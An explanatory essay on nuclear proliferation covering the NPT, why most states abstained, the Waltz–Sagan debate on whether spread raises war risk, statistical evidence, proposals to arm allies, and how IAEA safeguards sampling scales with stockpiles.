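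Many more countries could have acquired nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who runs a programme on nuclear weapons at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen states hedge by keeping some "nuclear latency", meaning part of what they would need to build a bomb.

### The bargain of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union, rivals in almost everything else, both wanted to keep the number down. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and produced the NPT in 1968. The UN's disarmament office reproduces its eleven articles in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The bargain is in these:

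- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help any other state make them.
- Article II forbids all other members to receive, make or seek help in making them.
- Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also forbids every member to export such material, or the special equipment for producing it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply.
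- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of technology.
- Article V promises non-nuclear members cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea that has since died.
- Article VI commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline.

The remaining articles are mostly procedural. Article VII leaves groups of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions. Article VIII provides for a review conference after five years, allows more at five-year intervals, and gives each nuclear-weapon state a veto over amendments. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which fixes the number at five and means that India, Israel and Pakistan could join only by disarming. Article X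 lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. It also called for members to decide after 25 years how long the treaty should last, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

The treaty was weak when it took effect in 1970. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also refused to join, and several of them had weapons programmes under way. Inspectors checked only what governments chose to declare. Article IV let members build plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. A member could therefore get within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking any rule.

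### Why most states stopped short

The difficulty of making bomb material held some states back, including Egypt. McNamara rated Egypt's motivation as moderate to high, but American agencies judged in 1966 that it would need substantial outside help. Lavoy recounts that President Nasser asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons, that both refused, and that Egypt gave up trying after its defeat in the 1967 war. No private group has made the material for a bomb.

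Some richer countries had the means to build nuclear weapons but held back. The Office of the Historian's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reprints a 1974 estimate in which American intelligence agencies found that West Germany, Sweden, Canada and Italy could have built bombs more easily than India or Israel. A 1963 estimate had put the cost of a basic capability, two weapons a year, at a relatively low level, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Pakistan and North Korea later showed that a poor country can build nuclear weapons if its government is willing to pay for them.

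Some of those richer countries had less need of a bomb because a nuclear power had promised to defend them. The United States gave security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that agreed to do without their own weapons. For East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, McNamara's table lists "USSR prohibits" instead of dates. American agencies predicted in 1960 that capable European states would hold back as long as the guarantees remained credible, and after France they did. But France and Britain had built bombs while inside the Western alliance, and Sweden and Switzerland abstained outside it, so a guarantee was neither sufficient nor necessary for restraint.

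It is also not always clear what an ally intended before it got its security guarantee. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues observe in *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) that Italy and Japan used their nuclear ambitions partly as leverage, to win commitments in exchange for giving those ambitions up. If so, some of the states that guarantees seem to have stopped from building weapons were at least partly bargaining.

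Exporters tightened their controls after India used ostensibly peaceful facilities to prepare its 1974 nuclear test. They drew up a "trigger list" of items to sell only under IAEA safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow voluntary guidelines on sensitive exports. The CIA essay had predicted that competition between suppliers would guarantee any determined buyer a source. This mostly did not happen, which is decent evidence that the agreement among exporters worked, although Pakistan got round it with the help of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The exporters were also lucky. American analysts concluded in 1985 that almost all the changes of the previous decade had raised the cost of a weapon or reduced the expected gain, and one cause was that nuclear power had lost much of its commercial appeal. The exporters' rules came too late to explain why Canada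 or Sweden had stopped.

Governments have also punished or attacked programmes directly. The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both methods have sometimes failed. North Korea built the bomb despite sanctions, and Iraq still had a secret programme when inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. Sanctions may work best by deterring governments from starting a programme, but such cases are hard to observe, so sanctions probably look less effective than they are. Governments may also be unwilling to use force. The Kennedy administration considered striking China's nuclear facilities, perhaps jointly with the Soviet Union, which declined. By September 1964 President Johnson's advisers had decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked.

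Robichaud thinks the most important factor may be a norm, a shared belief that a respectable country does not build the bomb. Regional treaties helped to spread this norm. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened in 1967 and bans nuclear weapons from the region. Each country that joined gave its neighbours a reason not to arm against it. Public opinion also mattered. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* describes intelligence estimates from 1963 and 1964 in which analysts thought a Japanese bomb unlikely, partly because of opposition at home. But norms are hard to separate from self-interest. The 1974 estimate attributed popular opposition in West Germany, Sweden, Canada and Italy to emotion and to fear that a bomb would invite attack or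 offend allies.

The simplest explanation is that most governments did not much want nuclear weapons. McNamara's table supports this with a column rating each country's motivation, which Kennedy left out when he spoke to reporters. McNamara rated ten countries low or very low, and of those only India went on to build a bomb. He had noted beside India's rating that it depended on China. Apart from France, which had already tested a bomb, he rated only China, Israel and Egypt above moderate, and China and Israel built bombs. A forecast based only on that column would have been much more accurate than Kennedy's.

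However, lack of interest partly overlaps with the other explanations. West Germany's interest was rated moderate while it had American protection, and nobody knows what the rating would have been without it. A government's interest can also change when a neighbour arms, as India's did.

### How much did the treaty itself cause?

The NPT now has 191 parties, but that doesn't show that the treaty stopped many of them from getting nuclear weapons. A government that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by joining, and one that wants them has a reason to stay out. If that alone determined who joined, nearly every member would comply even though the treaty had prevented nothing.

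A good deal of evidence supports this sorting. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out of the treaty while they built their bombs, and South Africa joined in 1991, after it had ended its programme. Joining did not stop governments that were set on a weapon. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes as members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In 1963, before the treaty existed, American officials had also recorded that most countries capable of building a weapon had little motivation to do so.

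But governments with little motivation to build a weapon in 1963 might have become more motivated later. The 1974 estimate gave Argentina an even chance of building one if international pressure failed to stop others, and described Taiwan as probably heading towards one, though neither built it. The treaty could have helped in such undecided cases by assuring each government that its rivals were bound too. It also strengthened other tools, because exporters could base their rules on Article III, and it was easier to assemble a coalition for sanctions against a government caught breaking a promise.

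No clean test can settle how much the treaty contributed, because almost every state is a member and the few outside differ from the members in their desire for a bomb. Alliances make its effect even harder to isolate. Robichaud cites archival work by the historian Jonathan Hunt, who found that private bargains within alliances restrained regional powers alongside the public bargain of the treaty. The treaty probably did more to help sustain restraint than to start it.

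### The treaty in 2026

The latest NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was the first time three in a row had failed. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the final draft because he could see it would not pass. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

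Iran was one problem, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers, who resisted serious talk of disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut from the draft or weakened, including a pledge of no first use, a successor to New START (the expired treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals), and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

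The treaty's obligations nonetheless remain in force, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out, and no member left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. People have also predicted before that broken disarmament promises would cause nonproliferation to collapse. The Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* reprints a warning to President Johnson that other states were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The superpowers did continue, and had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended, but nearly all other states still abstained.

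The pressure on security guarantees is more worrying, because these guarantees helped keep capable states from building weapons. Brewer and colleagues warned in 2020 that American allies were losing confidence in Washington's promises, that sanctions would weaken as countries found ways round them, and that Russia and China were displacing the United States as suppliers of reactors and attaching fewer conditions. They examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as possible future nuclear states. None of the three has built a weapon in the six years since, and the poor record of such warnings is a reason for some scepticism. But earlier forecasts were wrong mostly because they ignored states' motives, which are the basis of this warning.

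Recent wars may also have changed those motives, though it is hard to say in which direction. Ukraine gave up the weapons on its soil, and Russia later invaded it. Two nuclear-armed states have attacked Iran, a treaty member without a bomb. A government could conclude from either case that it needs a deterrent, or from Iran's case that starting to build one invites attack.

### What it took to keep the number low

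Withholding material and technology mainly delayed proliferation. The delay was useful because motives changed while it lasted. But two dozen states could now build the bomb, so the number that have it depends heavily on governments continuing not to want it.

Outside powers could influence what governments wanted because so few governments were involved. About thirty states, including the nine current holders, have had the bomb or much of what it takes to build one. A superpower could watch each of them, learn what it feared, and offer protection or threaten penalties accordingly. Nobody could watch a million people this closely or offer them a security guarantee.

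Nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to give up because they have no everyday use. A government could renounce them and, under Article IV, keep its nuclear power stations. Robichaud contrasts this with AI, which has widespread civilian uses. A company or country that renounced advanced AI would lose those uses as well.

Finally, the number of nuclear states rose by only about one a decade, which left decades to strengthen a treaty that was weak at first. Nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls after India's test in 1974, and the IAEA sought wider powers of inspection after discovering what Iraq had hidden until 1991.

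## Whether more nuclear-armed states make nuclear war more likely

Limiting the number of nuclear states was worthwhile only if having more of them would have been more dangerous. Most officials assumed it would be, but the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz did not. Most discussions of the question still begin with his dispute with Scott Sagan of Stanford University.

### Waltz's case for gradual spread

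Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, traced many wars to miscalculation. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although each thought their forces were evenly matched. Governments with conventional weapons risk such wars because they expect to survive a defeat. Nuclear weapons make the calculation much easier, because a leader doesn't need a close estimate of the enemy's strength to see that losing even a few cities would outweigh almost any gain. A country that can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities also has less need to seize territory for its own protection, which weakens another reason to fight.

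He thought the same logic would hold for poor and unstable states. A small arsenal can deter, because an attacker would have to know the number and location of the warheads and be sure that nobody will move or fire any of them before the strike lands. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command could promise to destroy only 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A new nuclear state might deter an attack with ten real weapons and ten dummies. Even reckless rulers such as Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya became cautious once foreign retaliation threatened their hold on power. And a government too unstable to plan ahead would seldom start a weapons programme, since it takes years of steady work to produce results.

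Waltz's best evidence was how existing nuclear states had behaved. The United States and the Soviet Union had avoided war with each other, even during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union and China had dealt with each other cautiously despite being bitter enemies with a long common border. He found it odd that people expected future nuclear states to do what no past ones had done.

Waltz defended only the slow spread of nuclear weapons, at about the pace of the first 35 years, when seven states had acquired them, and he called that slowness fortunate. He also didn't claim that nobody would ever use the weapons. If weak states did, he wrote, "the world will not end", and the superpowers would probably stay out. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon* recounts his later view that using a few warheads in a very limited way would probably lead to quick de-escalation. A reader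 who counts a regional nuclear war as a catastrophe could accept much of Waltz's reasoning and still reject his conclusion.

### Sagan's reply

Sagan grants that leaders don't want nuclear war, but objects that military organisations rather than leaders look after the weapons. In *More Will Be Worse* (1995), his half of a book he published with Waltz, he argues that these organisations follow routines, concentrate on narrow tasks and pursue interests of their own. Deterrence requires that nobody launches a preventive war while a rival is still building its arsenal, that each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and that no weapon goes off by accident or without authority. Waltz expected states to meet these requirements out of self-interest, but Sagan expected their armed forces to fall short.

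Sagan argues that military officers are more inclined than civilians to think war inevitable, to prefer attacking, and to leave the political aftermath to others. General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force chief of staff, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew, but President Eisenhower rejected the idea in 1954. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) finds the same desire for preventive war behind Brasstacks, an Indian exercise in the winter of 1986–87 that involved an estimated 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. According to a senior associate of General Sundarji, the Indian army chief, Sundarji hoped to provoke Pakistan into a response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. The commander of India's western army later wrote that the prime minister had not known of the plan. Other scholars think the crisis arose from a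 misunderstanding over an ordinary exercise.

Routines can also make weapons easy to find. In the early 1970s the US Navy tapped an undersea cable serving a Soviet missile-submarine base and learned enough to trail the submarines on patrol in the Pacific. The crew found the cable because the Soviets had posted a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. Pakistani road crews later revealed the location of missiles at Sargodha by building unusually wide bends outside the garages.

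In Sagan's theory, accidents are likely when a system is too complex for anyone to foresee all its failures and moves too fast for anyone to stop them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a Californian base, then launched the tenth on a previously scheduled test without considering how Soviet leaders might interpret it. Two days later, radar operators reported that a missile was about to explode near Tampa, Florida, because a technician had loaded a training tape. India and Pakistan have simpler arsenals but far less warning time. Just before Pakistan's 1998 tests, its intelligence officers wrongly told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site.

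Much of this evidence comes from the two superpowers, which never fought a nuclear war. It shows that even experienced holders pose some risk, so each new holder adds some unless it makes the others safer. The evidence doesn't establish that newcomers are riskier. Sagan replies that the American armed forces are unusually professional and under firm civilian control, so problems found there should be more serious elsewhere. That is plausible, but newcomers also have some advantages. India, and probably Pakistan, kept warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, which the superpowers did not. Civilians also overruled the generals in Washington in 1954 and in Delhi in 1987, as Waltz would have predicted.

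### Kargil in 1999 and the fighting of 2025

In May 1999 India discovered Pakistani soldiers in mountain positions on its side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed states fought near the town of Kargil for almost two months, and more than 1,000 soldiers died. The fighting ended when Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw. The conflict challenged an earlier claim by Devin Hagerty, an optimistic scholar, that no law of international relations was more "ironclad" than that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other.

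Sagan thinks the Pakistani army started the operation partly because it trusted the nuclear balance to stop India from hitting back hard. Specialists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which states feel freer to fight limited conflicts when both sides are more confident that the fighting won't become nuclear. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, draws the opposite lesson, that nuclear caution best explains why there was no full-scale war. Indian forces stayed on their side of the line throughout, but the reason is uncertain. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) presents two explanations. One relies on India's army chief, who said the government wanted international support. The other rejects world opinion as the reason and attributes India's restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but no public statement from Indian leaders confirms it.

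In May 2025, after gunmen massacred tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets well inside Pakistan, which it had avoided doing in the 1999 Kargil conflict. The two countries exchanged missile and drone attacks for four days before a ceasefire. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of the crises since Kargil, finds that deterrence has "undoubtedly" helped to prevent full-scale conflict since 1998. India and Pakistan fought their third war in 1971 and have not fought another on that scale. But they also avoided one between 1971 and 1998, and for most of that time neither had a usable arsenal, so "undoubtedly" seems too strong.

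Outsiders helped end the fighting in both cases. Harvard's Belfer Center lists fear of nuclear escalation among the reasons the United States tried to broker the 2025 ceasefire. Sagan had foreseen that other nuclear powers might restrain a crisis this way, and also that a weaker state might take more risks because it expected to be rescued.

### Formal arguments that spread reduces deliberate war

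Waltz remarked that a Soviet leader planning a move in Europe had to worry about Britain, France and China as well as the United States. Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, are the economists most associated with the formal version of this idea. The argument needs four premises:

1. A government starts a nuclear war only by choice, when it expects to come out ahead.
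2. To come out ahead, it must be able to withstand retaliation from its victim.
3. It must also have enough weapons left afterwards to deter every other nuclear state.
4. Each additional nuclear state makes that third condition harder to meet.

If all four premises hold, each state becomes less likely to attack as the number of nuclear states rises. This decrease might be large enough to outweigh the greater number of possible attackers. The first premise excludes accidents. The third assumes that bystanders would punish a weakened attacker or take advantage of it, but a distant power might not bother.

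Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker reached a similar conclusion in 1982 with a different argument. They assumed that a conflict between two states can turn nuclear when only one has nuclear weapons, as in 1945, but not when both do, because each deters the other. On these assumptions, the chance of a conflict between two states becoming nuclear falls to zero "when all nations are nuclear armed". *More Will Be Worse* quotes this line.

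As more states acquire nuclear weapons, the number of pairs in which only one state is armed rises until about half the world has them. Nine of the UN's 193 members are armed now, which makes 9 × 184, or 1,656, such pairs. The number would peak at 9,312 and return to 1,656 only when 184 states were armed. Most of these pairs have no quarrel, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and Riker recommended "selective" spread to states that face a nuclear-armed adversary. Even selective spread creates new unequal pairs, however. Pakistan's bomb gave it parity with India and an advantage over Iran and Afghanistan.

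Fifteen years after their first paper, Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, advised caution about using models to answer this question. To show whether total risk rises or falls, a model must predict the size of the change in each state's risk when another state acquires nuclear weapons, not only the direction. This is the problem behind the 1/n test described earlier. Most models in economics and political science, they wrote, cannot predict the size of such a change. They added that proliferation probably has its main effect through accidents and other inadvertent behaviour.

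Some invented figures illustrate why accidents matter so much here. If two nuclear states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a war deliberately and a 0.2% chance of starting one by accident, their combined risk is about 1.4% a year. If seven more states join, and deterrence works so well that the deliberate risk per state falls to 0.05% while the accident risk per state stays the same, the combined risk rises to about 2.25%, and accidents account for four fifths of it.

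### What the statistics can show

Researchers usually compare pairs of countries year by year to see whether pairs with nuclear weapons fight more or less than other pairs. Bailo and Goldsmith give the raw figures for 1954 to 2010, using a conflict score that reaches 7 in the worst cases.

| Who has nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
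| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

States tend to acquire nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies, so we can't conclude from the table that the weapons make them fight. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of all the conflict in the bottom row. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, and some of these, such as Britain and France, would have been at peace anyway. The top row is full of pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, from which we can learn little about how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb.

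One way round this is to look only at states already in a crisis. *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (Asal and Beardsley 2007) found that crises involving nuclear states were more likely to end without violence, and that war became less likely as the number of nuclear states in the crisis rose. This is the best statistical support for Waltz. However, the study counted the nuclear states in each crisis, not in the world, and more nuclear states might mean more crises. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) partly answers this objection. Using all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and correcting for two kinds of selection, it again found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence. It also found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

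A 2009 study of all pairs of states implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) reran its data and code and traced that figure to a computational error. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) used better methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They also found that these pairs were not significantly more or less prone to smaller clashes, after accounting for their earlier history. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, apparently because states that have the bomb expand their interests and come into conflict with countries they had not fought before.

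A result that is "not significant" doesn't mean that the effect is zero. Only one of the 44 pairs, India and Pakistan, fought a war by the usual threshold of a thousand battle deaths (Kargil), so even a large deterrent effect could go undetected. The findings also depend on the method. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's data, handling differences among pairs in other ways. The evidence that nuclear states behave more aggressively weakened, but a deterrent effect remained, with other states less likely to target them in military disputes.

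Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much conflict India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–United States would have had without nuclear weapons on both sides. They compared each pair with an artificial one built from a blend of other pairs. Only one of the three had the extra conventional conflict that the stability–instability paradox predicts. Some of the conflict may have taken indirect forms instead. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) counted indirect conflicts as well as direct ones and found pairs of nuclear-armed states significantly more likely to engage in them.

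All these studies measure conventional fighting, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945, but conventional war could become less likely while the nuclear balance becomes more dangerous. In Trager's model (*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because both sides fear it would escalate to nuclear war.

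### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is the fact that optimists cite most, and one can calculate how much it proves. If nuclear wars begin at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is

chance of no war = e^(−81r)

The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war falls to 5% when r is about 3.0/81, or 3.7% a year. Any lower rate gives a higher chance, so it is compatible with the record at 95% confidence. At 3.7% a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 19 years would be about even.

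The 81 years without nuclear war are weak evidence that the annual risk is low. The chance of going that long without one is 44% if the risk is 1% a year, and 92% if it is 0.1% a year. Someone who started out thinking these two rates equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher.

The calculation is even less informative about the effect of more states getting the bomb. If the risk depends on the number of holders, the relevant count is the years each state has had the bomb, about 519 in total for today's nine. The upper limit is then 0.58% per holder per year, or about 5.2% a year for all nine together. This is higher than the 3.7% limit because the early decades, when there were few holders, are weaker evidence about the present. There was no nuclear war when two states had the bomb and none when nine did, so the record cannot show whether the extra seven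 raised or lowered the risk.

Near misses might help, since there have been more of them. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, but they declined to estimate a probability because experts disagree about how close each one came. Some experts think many came quite close, while others think none has since 1945. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is a good reason for caution in policy, but it is a less fair test of who is right, since no number of peaceful years could refute Sagan.

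### The case for arming chosen allies

Policymakers usually have to decide about proliferation country by country, and the idea of making exceptions for allies is old. Dalton (2026) describes a debate in Washington in the 1960s, when some officials thought that nuclear weapons in the hands of a few allies might add to American security. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, published a rebuttal. Chevreuil (2026) dates the revival of this idea, called "friendly proliferation", to Donald Trump's first administration. As a candidate in 2016, Trump had called Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons inevitable and potentially beneficial.

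In "America's Allies Should Go Nuclear", published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025, Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond of the University of Oklahoma argue that Washington should encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to build nuclear weapons (reproduced in Vandenbroeck, *Selective Proliferation Will Strengthen the Global Order*). They argue that a nuclear-armed Japan could deter attacks on East Asia more credibly than the United States can. China might doubt that Washington would risk nuclear war over the region, but Japan is close by and its own security depends on what happens there. They consider theft and recklessness unlikely because all three countries are stable and have professional armed forces under civilian control. They concede that the chance of an accident would rise, but think it so small that the gains would outweigh it. They don't expect a chain reaction of further proliferation,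 because past ones followed existing rivalries such as India's with Pakistan. Under their proposal, each country would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly and should consider promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

*The Perils of "Selective Proliferation" for U.S. Allies and the Global Order* (Albessard, 2025) replies that selective proliferation overlooks the years between deciding to build a bomb and having a force that can deter an attack. In that time China or North Korea might bomb Japanese facilities, and the United States might be less willing to defend an ally that had broken ranks. Internal Japanese government studies in 1968, 1970 and 1995 all concluded that a bomb would probably make the country less secure. Albessard also expects South Korea to follow Japan, and thinks China and Russia might then openly support Iran's programme. *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation*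 (Foley, Jacobin, 2025) extends the last point, arguing that if Washington lets its allies build bombs, other nuclear powers will see no reason not to do the same for theirs.

Graefrath and Raymond are probably right that these three governments would be careful holders, and a careful holder adds little risk of its own. Critics of the proposal mostly worry about how other states would react, and here it is weaker. Graefrath and Raymond assume that Washington can limit which states get the bomb, yet they admit that a Japanese bomb might push South Korea to build one. But the alternative, relying on American nuclear guarantees, may be getting worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) argues that these guarantees have been both stabilising and destabilising, and that losing them could be destabilising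 too. On this account, new nuclear states might strengthen deterrence while making crises harder to predict.

### Holders that cannot be deterred

Waltz's argument depends on three conditions: those who hold nuclear weapons have cities to lose, their rulers want to stay in power, and victims can identify the attacker. States mostly meet these conditions. Waltz thought no government would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because it could not be sure of staying hidden. The risk of discovery is less of a deterrent to a private group without territory, and does not deter someone willing to die in the attack.

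The formal arguments fail for such holders too. Third parties cannot restrain an attacker who doesn't care what happens afterwards, and giving both sides the weapon helps only if each has something the other can threaten. There is then no reason to expect the risk per holder to fall as the number of holders grows, and total risk rises as the formula for independent holders predicts. Sagan's account of accidents, by contrast, applies to any organisation, deterrable or not, that runs a complex system with little time to correct mistakes.

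Even among states, Waltz was optimistic about slow proliferation, with one more state acquiring nuclear weapons every five years. He thought rapid changes could be unsettling, and he did not argue that the world would be safe if dozens of states acquired the bomb within a few years.

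## Nuclear inspections: how the work grows with states, sites and suppliers

Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons only if they notice who is trying to build them. The IAEA's inspectors do most of that work, and their experience is the best evidence on whether monitoring gets harder as more actors hold a technology. Adding a state usually increases the work less than adding material, places to hide a plant, or firms able to make the equipment.

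### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards follow much the same sequence in every NPT member without nuclear weapons:

1. The government declares its nuclear facilities, hands over their design plans, and reports how much uranium and plutonium each one holds. Inspectors visit to see whether the building matches the plans.
2. Each facility keeps accounts, much as a bank does. About once a year, staff measure everything on the premises and compare it with what the books predict: opening stock, plus deliveries, minus shipments. The agency calls the gap "material unaccounted for". It is seldom exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes.
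3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. While the seals stay intact and the recordings have no gaps, they can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.
4. Inspectors return to count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and take samples for a laboratory.
5. Once a year the agency draws a conclusion about each state. If a state is breaking its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can report it to the UN Security Council. As Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

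The IAEA doesn't count any country's warheads, and its safeguards conclusions vary in scope. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan cover only the items each has placed under safeguards, and those for the five recognised nuclear powers cover only selected facilities.

To plan inspections, the agency has to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters. It uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing,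 so a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

The agency also has to decide how quickly it must detect a loss of material. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, planners assume that the state has already built and tested every other part of a bomb, so the time allowed for detection is about the time needed to turn the diverted material into weapon components. The resulting goals are one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

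### Why a bigger stockpile takes more checking

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they check a random sample. Suppose a store holds N containers and the operator has secretly emptied d of them. If inspectors check n, the chance that they miss all the empty ones is about (1 − n/N)^d. Call the largest chance of a miss they will accept β. Solving for n gives the agency's standard approximation:

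n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The significant quantity determines d. If each container holds 5 kg of uranium-235, someone who wants 25 kg has to empty five of them, so d is 5. For a 90% chance of detecting this, β is 0.1 and inspectors must check 37% of the containers, however many there are.

| Containers in store | Emptied containers | Containers to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 37 |
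| 1,000 | 5 | 369 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3,690 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 |

The last row shows why sampling for inspections is so different from an opinion poll. A poll measures a share, so it needs about the same number of respondents in a small country as in a large one. Inspectors looking for an operator who had emptied 5% of the containers would likewise need to check 45 of 1,000, hardly more than the 37 they would check of 100. But a bomb takes the same amount of material however much the state owns, so the share inspectors must be able to detect shrinks as the stockpile grows, and the sample has to grow in proportion. The same would be true of inspectors looking for a fixed number of missing chips in a data centre.

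The number of states has little effect on this calculation. If ten states have 100 containers each, inspectors check 37 in each, or 370 altogether, which is almost the same as for one state with 1,000 containers. But each additional state means another agreement to negotiate, more travel and another government that might cheat. If all ten cheated and inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each one, they would miss one on average.

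Instead of emptying one container, an operator could remove a little material from each of many. A quick radiation check might not reveal this, so inspectors combine fast checks on a large sample with precise measurements on a small one. In plants that process material in bulk, such as those that extract plutonium from spent fuel, inspectors may have no separate items to count. A plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it with an error of 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the amount the agency wants to detect. The agency cannot tell from accounts alone whether such a plant has lost a bomb's worth, so it also has to rely on cameras, continuous monitoring and more frequent stocktaking.

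### False alarms grow too

Every measurement can also raise an alarm when nothing is missing. If this happens in 1% of checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 31% with 37 checks and 97.5% with 369. Inspectors at the larger store should therefore expect a false alarm on almost every visit, and someone has to investigate each one before the agency can draw a conclusion.

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but they will then miss more real losses. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a false-alarm rate of 1% means raising the alarm when the shortfall exceeds 2.3 standard deviations. Cutting the rate to 0.1%, which would bring the larger store back to about a 31% chance of a false alarm, requires a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations. The chance of detecting a true shortfall of three standard deviations in a single check then drops from 75% to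 46%. Inspectors can recover the lost sensitivity with better instruments or repeated measurements, but both cost money.

### What the agency has to work with

The IAEA applied safeguards in 175 states in 2010 and 190 in 2024. By the early 2020s, those states held more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material at about 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors spent 13,000 to 14,000 days a year in the field, or about ten per location. The agency's regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year, or less than €750 per significant quantity. About half of the states have so little material that simplified agreements exempt them from most routine inspection, which is another reason the number of states is a poor guide to the workload.

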